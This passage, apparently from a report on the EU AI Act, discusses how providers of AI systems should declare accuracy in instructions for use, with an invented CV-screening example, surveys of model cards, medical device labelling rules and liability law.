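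Calling a system "suitable" also means judging how many errors are acceptable. The company can report 70% for foreign qualifications, but an employer that recruits mainly abroad may reasonably decide that this is too low.

Makers of medical AI often publish no results for separate patient groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) cites an analysis in which fewer than 4% of approved devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% came with results by age group.

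#### "May make mistakes"

A general warning that the system can make mistakes is true whether the system is right 50% or 99.9% of the time, so no test result could contradict it. A recruiter can't learn from it which answers to check or how many errors to expect. Article 13 requires instructions for use to include the known and foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, and a general warning includes none. "The system is wrong about 3 in 10 applicants with foreign qualifications" is a better warning because the recruiter then knows to read those applications.

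### A model entry for the screening system

The company could put the following on the first page of its instructions. The version number and date are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Subject | Text for employers and recruiters |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | On average, the system judged 89 of every 100 test applications correctly. On similar applications, expect an average between 87% and 91% across employers. |
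| Your own job requirements | With your wording, expect a long-run accuracy between about 84% and 94%. List one requirement per line. One recruiter who used a single long sentence got 78%. |
| Repeated answers | About 7 in 100 applications get a different answer if you submit them again. If this happens, read the application yourself. |
| Wrong rejections | In the first test run, 20 of the 90 applicants the system rejected were qualified. |
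| Foreign qualifications | The system was right on 70% of these applications (likely range 62% to 78%). Read them in full. |
| Version and test | Version 2.1, tested in October 2026 on 500 past applications, 120 of them with foreign qualifications. |
| Not tested | Scanned or translated CVs, and occupations and languages missing from the attached list. |
| New tests | We repeat the test every month and before each new version. Check a sample of answers yourself if you start recruiting for a new occupation or from a new country. |

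The accuracy line combines a measurement with a forecast, and the word "similar" limits when the forecast applies. The range of 87% to 91% is the confidence interval for average accuracy across employers. Readers can do without the term "confidence interval", but they need to know that the range doesn't describe their own results.

The next line gives the prediction interval for a single employer's long-run accuracy. Over 100 applications, accuracy anywhere from 81% to 97% would be normal, so the following page should give small employers that wider range. The 78% accuracy figure belongs on the front page because it falls outside the forecast and the employer can avoid the format that caused it.

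A recruiter can see from the figure of 7 in 100 that a changed answer isn't necessarily a malfunction. The figure is itself an estimate, and five runs of 500 applications give it an interval of about 6 to 9 in 100. The company could print that range, but doing so wouldn't change what the recruiter should do.

The line on wrong rejections keeps readers from assuming that 89% applies equally to every "yes" and "no". The count in that line comes from one run, in which 80% of applicants were qualified, and would change with a different mix. The company should replace this count with an average over all runs once it has calculated one.

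A figure for foreign qualifications is useful only because recruiters can recognise the applications it covers. The employer can also estimate the workload from the instruction to read these applications in full. If their share is similar to that in the test, recruiters would have to read a quarter of all applications in full.

The version line lets a recruiter compare the version number on her screen with the one in the document. If they differ, the figures may no longer apply. For the line on untested cases, the company can start from the questions that Punzi and colleagues wrote for recruitment systems, including which languages the system supports for CVs and job descriptions and whether the instructions cover the limits of the test data. Each case listed is one for which the company has no result, good or bad.

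The last line assigns the company to check for changes in the model and the employer to check for changes in its applicants, since the employer will know about those first. The front page doesn't need to include the internal limit that triggers an investigation, which is a monthly average below 87.6%.

The technical documentation contains everything an authority would need to verify these lines. It includes the 50,000 answers from 500 applications, 20 wordings and five runs, along with each recruiter's text and score. It also includes the exact name and host of the upstream model, the prompt templates the company tried and rejected, the split of the variance, the formulas for the intervals, the reasons for the choice of metric, and the signed test reports. The employer doesn't need any of this to decide which applications to read.

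### Concise and complete

The entry is about a page long, but complete information on the screening system would fill many more. Because Article 13 allows instructions "in an appropriate digital format", the provider can show a short page first and link each line to more detail.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website on this principle for published AI test results. By default, readers see a plain-language summary with fixed notes on what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. A research mode shows the settings and lists any that are missing. If nobody recorded the prompt settings, for example, the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The design draws on interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The policy staff said they had little time to piece together technical details. Reuel and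 colleagues have not yet systematically tested how well readers use the site.

The objection to layers is that they give a provider somewhere to hide bad results. The screening company could print 89% on the first page and 70% for foreign qualifications on page 14 without stating anything false. Even a well-meant summary would leave out too much if it gave a single "main caveat", because the screening system has at least three: foreign qualifications, the employer's wording and changed answers.

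In a small experiment at BNP Paribas, Quériaux and colleagues had ten people answer questions about a set of test results, first from the raw files and then from a dashboard with an overview and expandable details. The average time per question fell from 56 seconds to 30. But the dashboard combined several tests into one score, which made it harder to see how many tests lay behind each result. Most participants were research staff, and some of the gain may have come from practice because everyone used the raw files first.

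The company can limit the danger by requiring the first page to state any limitation that would change what a recruiter does with an application, or that makes the main figure wrong for readers who can tell they are affected. Under this rule, foreign qualifications, the one-line format and changed answers go on the first page, and the split of the variance can come later.

The dashboard also lists failed requirements first, and the company could likewise list the groups with the lowest accuracy first. It should then give the size of each group, because small groups can score low by chance. If ten groups of 50 applicants all had a true accuracy of 89%, the lowest measured accuracy among them would still be about 82% on average.

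Providers can also update digital instructions after sale. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes that providers collect problem reports from deployers and add what they learn to the instructions for all customers. If one employer found that the system misread Hungarian nursing diplomas, the updated instructions would tell the others. The provider should date and keep every edition, because an employer may later have to show what the instructions contained when it rejected an applicant.

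### Low figures and excluded uses

A provider that fears liability might declare 75%, since customers would rarely get less. But the provider expects a higher level, so the statement would not be "correct" as Article 13 requires. An authority could discover this by comparing the instructions with the test reports in the technical documentation.

A figure that is too low also does practical harm. Recruiters who expect one wrong answer in four may overrule more of the right ones. They would have no reason to report a fall from 89% to 78%, because 78% is still above the 75% they were told to expect.

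Declaring a low accuracy figure could also suggest that the system isn't accurate enough to sell. Schnurr proposes that the minimum "appropriate" accuracy under Article 15 should normally be the average accuracy of people doing the same task, or that of a better non-AI system if one is in common use. A provider that fell short would have to prove that its system's benefits outweigh the risks. The proposal comes from CERRE, a think tank whose project was supported by Amazon, Microsoft and others, and it doesn't bind any authority. If authorities adopted it, a provider that declared a deliberately low figure might have to explain why its product should be on the market.

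The company could instead raise the figure by excluding difficult uses. If it restricted its system to domestic careers, it could declare 95%. Article 26 requires deployers to follow a system's instructions for use, so an employer that submitted foreign applications anyway would also take on more of the blame for errors.

Some exclusions are justified, since a provider with no results for ship's engineers should not sell the product for hiring them. An exclusion is suspect if the provider knows that customers will ignore it. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover known or foreseeable risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An employer that advertises to the public can hardly prevent people with foreign diplomas from applying, so the provider would have to describe the risk these applicants face even if it had excluded them. The provider's advertising also helps define the intended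 purpose, so it cannot promise "screening for every applicant" in a brochure and withdraw the promise in the instructions.

The company can enforce an exclusion through the software. The software could detect a foreign qualification and pass the application to a recruiter without accepting or rejecting it. Those applicants might wait longer for a reply, and the company should tell employers about this.

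### What existing documents report

Most published documentation gives less information than the model entry. Choi and colleagues surveyed 300 models and found three whose cards had results from more than one training run and none whose card gave a failure rate. In their random sample, 73% of cards gave some test score, almost always for a single version. They weren't looking for how much repeated answers from one finished model vary, which is the variation a recruiter sees.

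Reuel and colleagues checked about 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The comparison makes no allowance for chance, so chance alone may explain some of these differences.

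The closest current example of reporting on repeated runs comes from Anthropic, a developer of upstream models. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports most scores as averages over five trials with the default sampling settings, and gives 95% intervals for some of them. Fable 5.1 met every grading criterion on 19.09% of 1,235 legal tasks (± 0.92, over five runs). If the ± marks a 95% interval, it probably covers only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, since an interval that allowed for a different sample of similar tasks would be closer to ±2 points.

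On average, the same model met 90.81% of the individual criteria on those legal tasks. A seller of legal software could truthfully advertise 19% if it counted finished tasks, or 91% if it counted criteria.

The card also warns that scores on OfficeQA, a test of reasoning over financial documents, depend heavily on the test set-up. On the harder version of the test, Anthropic measured 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5 using extracted text. Databricks, which created the test, measured 57.9% for the closely related Claude Fable 5 using images of the pages. The screening company can't copy any of these figures into its instructions, because they describe the upstream model on public tests.

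Averages and intervals don't show how often an individual answer changes, and results across prompt wordings are even harder to find. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) compares several documentation formats and reports that model cards don't require developers to disclose prompt wordings and rarely show how results vary with sampling settings or seeds. The paper proposes "fairness cards" that would require both, along with evaluation dates and numbered versions of the wordings.

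#### Medical labelling

Medicine has a longer tradition of telling users how a product performs. *One Size Fits None* (2025) calls for medical AI to come with something like the leaflet in a box of medicine, including results for subgroups and a warning about any group that was probably under-represented in the data.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued non-binding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, with an example model card in an appendix. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA releases draft guidance on submission recommendations*, the label should cover the model's inputs and outputs, performance data and metrics, monitoring and "all known limitations", at a reading level that suits the user. The list doesn't include run-to-run variation or prompt sensitivity as separate items, but a manufacturer that had measured them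 would have to include them among the known limitations.

The FDA's work on language models is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

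American law has a counterpart to the AI Act's rule on planned changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes "predetermined change control plans", which let a manufacturer make certain changes without a new submission. A plan includes performance requirements for the changes and rules on labelling or notification. Article 13(3)(c) of the AI Act also requires the provider to describe changes it has already planned, but doesn't itself set a performance requirement for them.

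Manufacturers publish less than these recommendations call for. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 519 public FDA summaries of AI devices and found that they concentrate on technical performance. None contained evidence on all six principles of FUTURE-AI, a set of guidelines for trustworthy medical AI. The paper notes that a manufacturer may have evidence that it didn't include in the public summary.

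The nearest legal precedent for the model entry is the EU regulation on laboratory tests, (EU) 2017/746, which lists repeatability and reproducibility among the performance characteristics that manufacturers give in the instructions for use. A laboratory therefore learns how closely two measurements of the same blood sample should agree. The regulation on other medical devices, (EU) 2017/745, requires software to be designed for repeatability and prohibits labels and advertising that may mislead users about a device's performance. The AI Act has no equally explicit rule on repeatability, but manufacturers of laboratory tests have shown that ordinary instructions can include such figures.

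### If the declaration is wrong

A declaration can be correct and still turn out badly for some customers. If the company calculated its range of 84% to 94% properly, about one employer in 20 would still get a result outside it, so one such result doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. An unconditional claim of "at least 85%", however, would be disproved by a single employer with a long-run accuracy of 80%. The company also needs test records showing that it had good reason for the range when it printed it.

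Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a provider that breaches its obligations, including the duty to supply correct instructions, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower. If the screening company had a turnover of €10 million, its maximum would be €300,000. A separate limit of €7.5 million or 1% applies to a company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. For the screening company, that limit would be €100,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider factors such as the gravity of the breach and whether it was intentional or negligent.

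Losing sales could cost the company more than the fine. A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its deployers. An authority can also order such measures. The company cannot face these consequences for its CV-screening product until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies earlier, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its labelling and instructions for use. Describing a melanoma app as "suitable for everyone" encourages people with dark skin to rely on it, so a court could take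 that description into account if the app missed their cancers.

Cautious wording gives a manufacturer limited protection from liability. According to the directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. It also can't exclude its liability by contract. If it fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Manufacturers therefore have another reason to keep individual test results.

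The directive would rarely help a nurse whom the screening system wrongly rejected. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and certain damage to property and data. Neither discrimination nor the income lost from not getting the job counts by itself. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so she would have to rely mainly on national law and employment discrimination rules.

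Her claim would normally be against the employer, which could then try to recover its losses from the screening company under their contract. If the instructions gave the 89% figure without mentioning foreign qualifications, the employer could argue that it had no warning. If the first page included the 70% figure and the advice to read such applications in full, the employer would have to explain why nobody had read hers.
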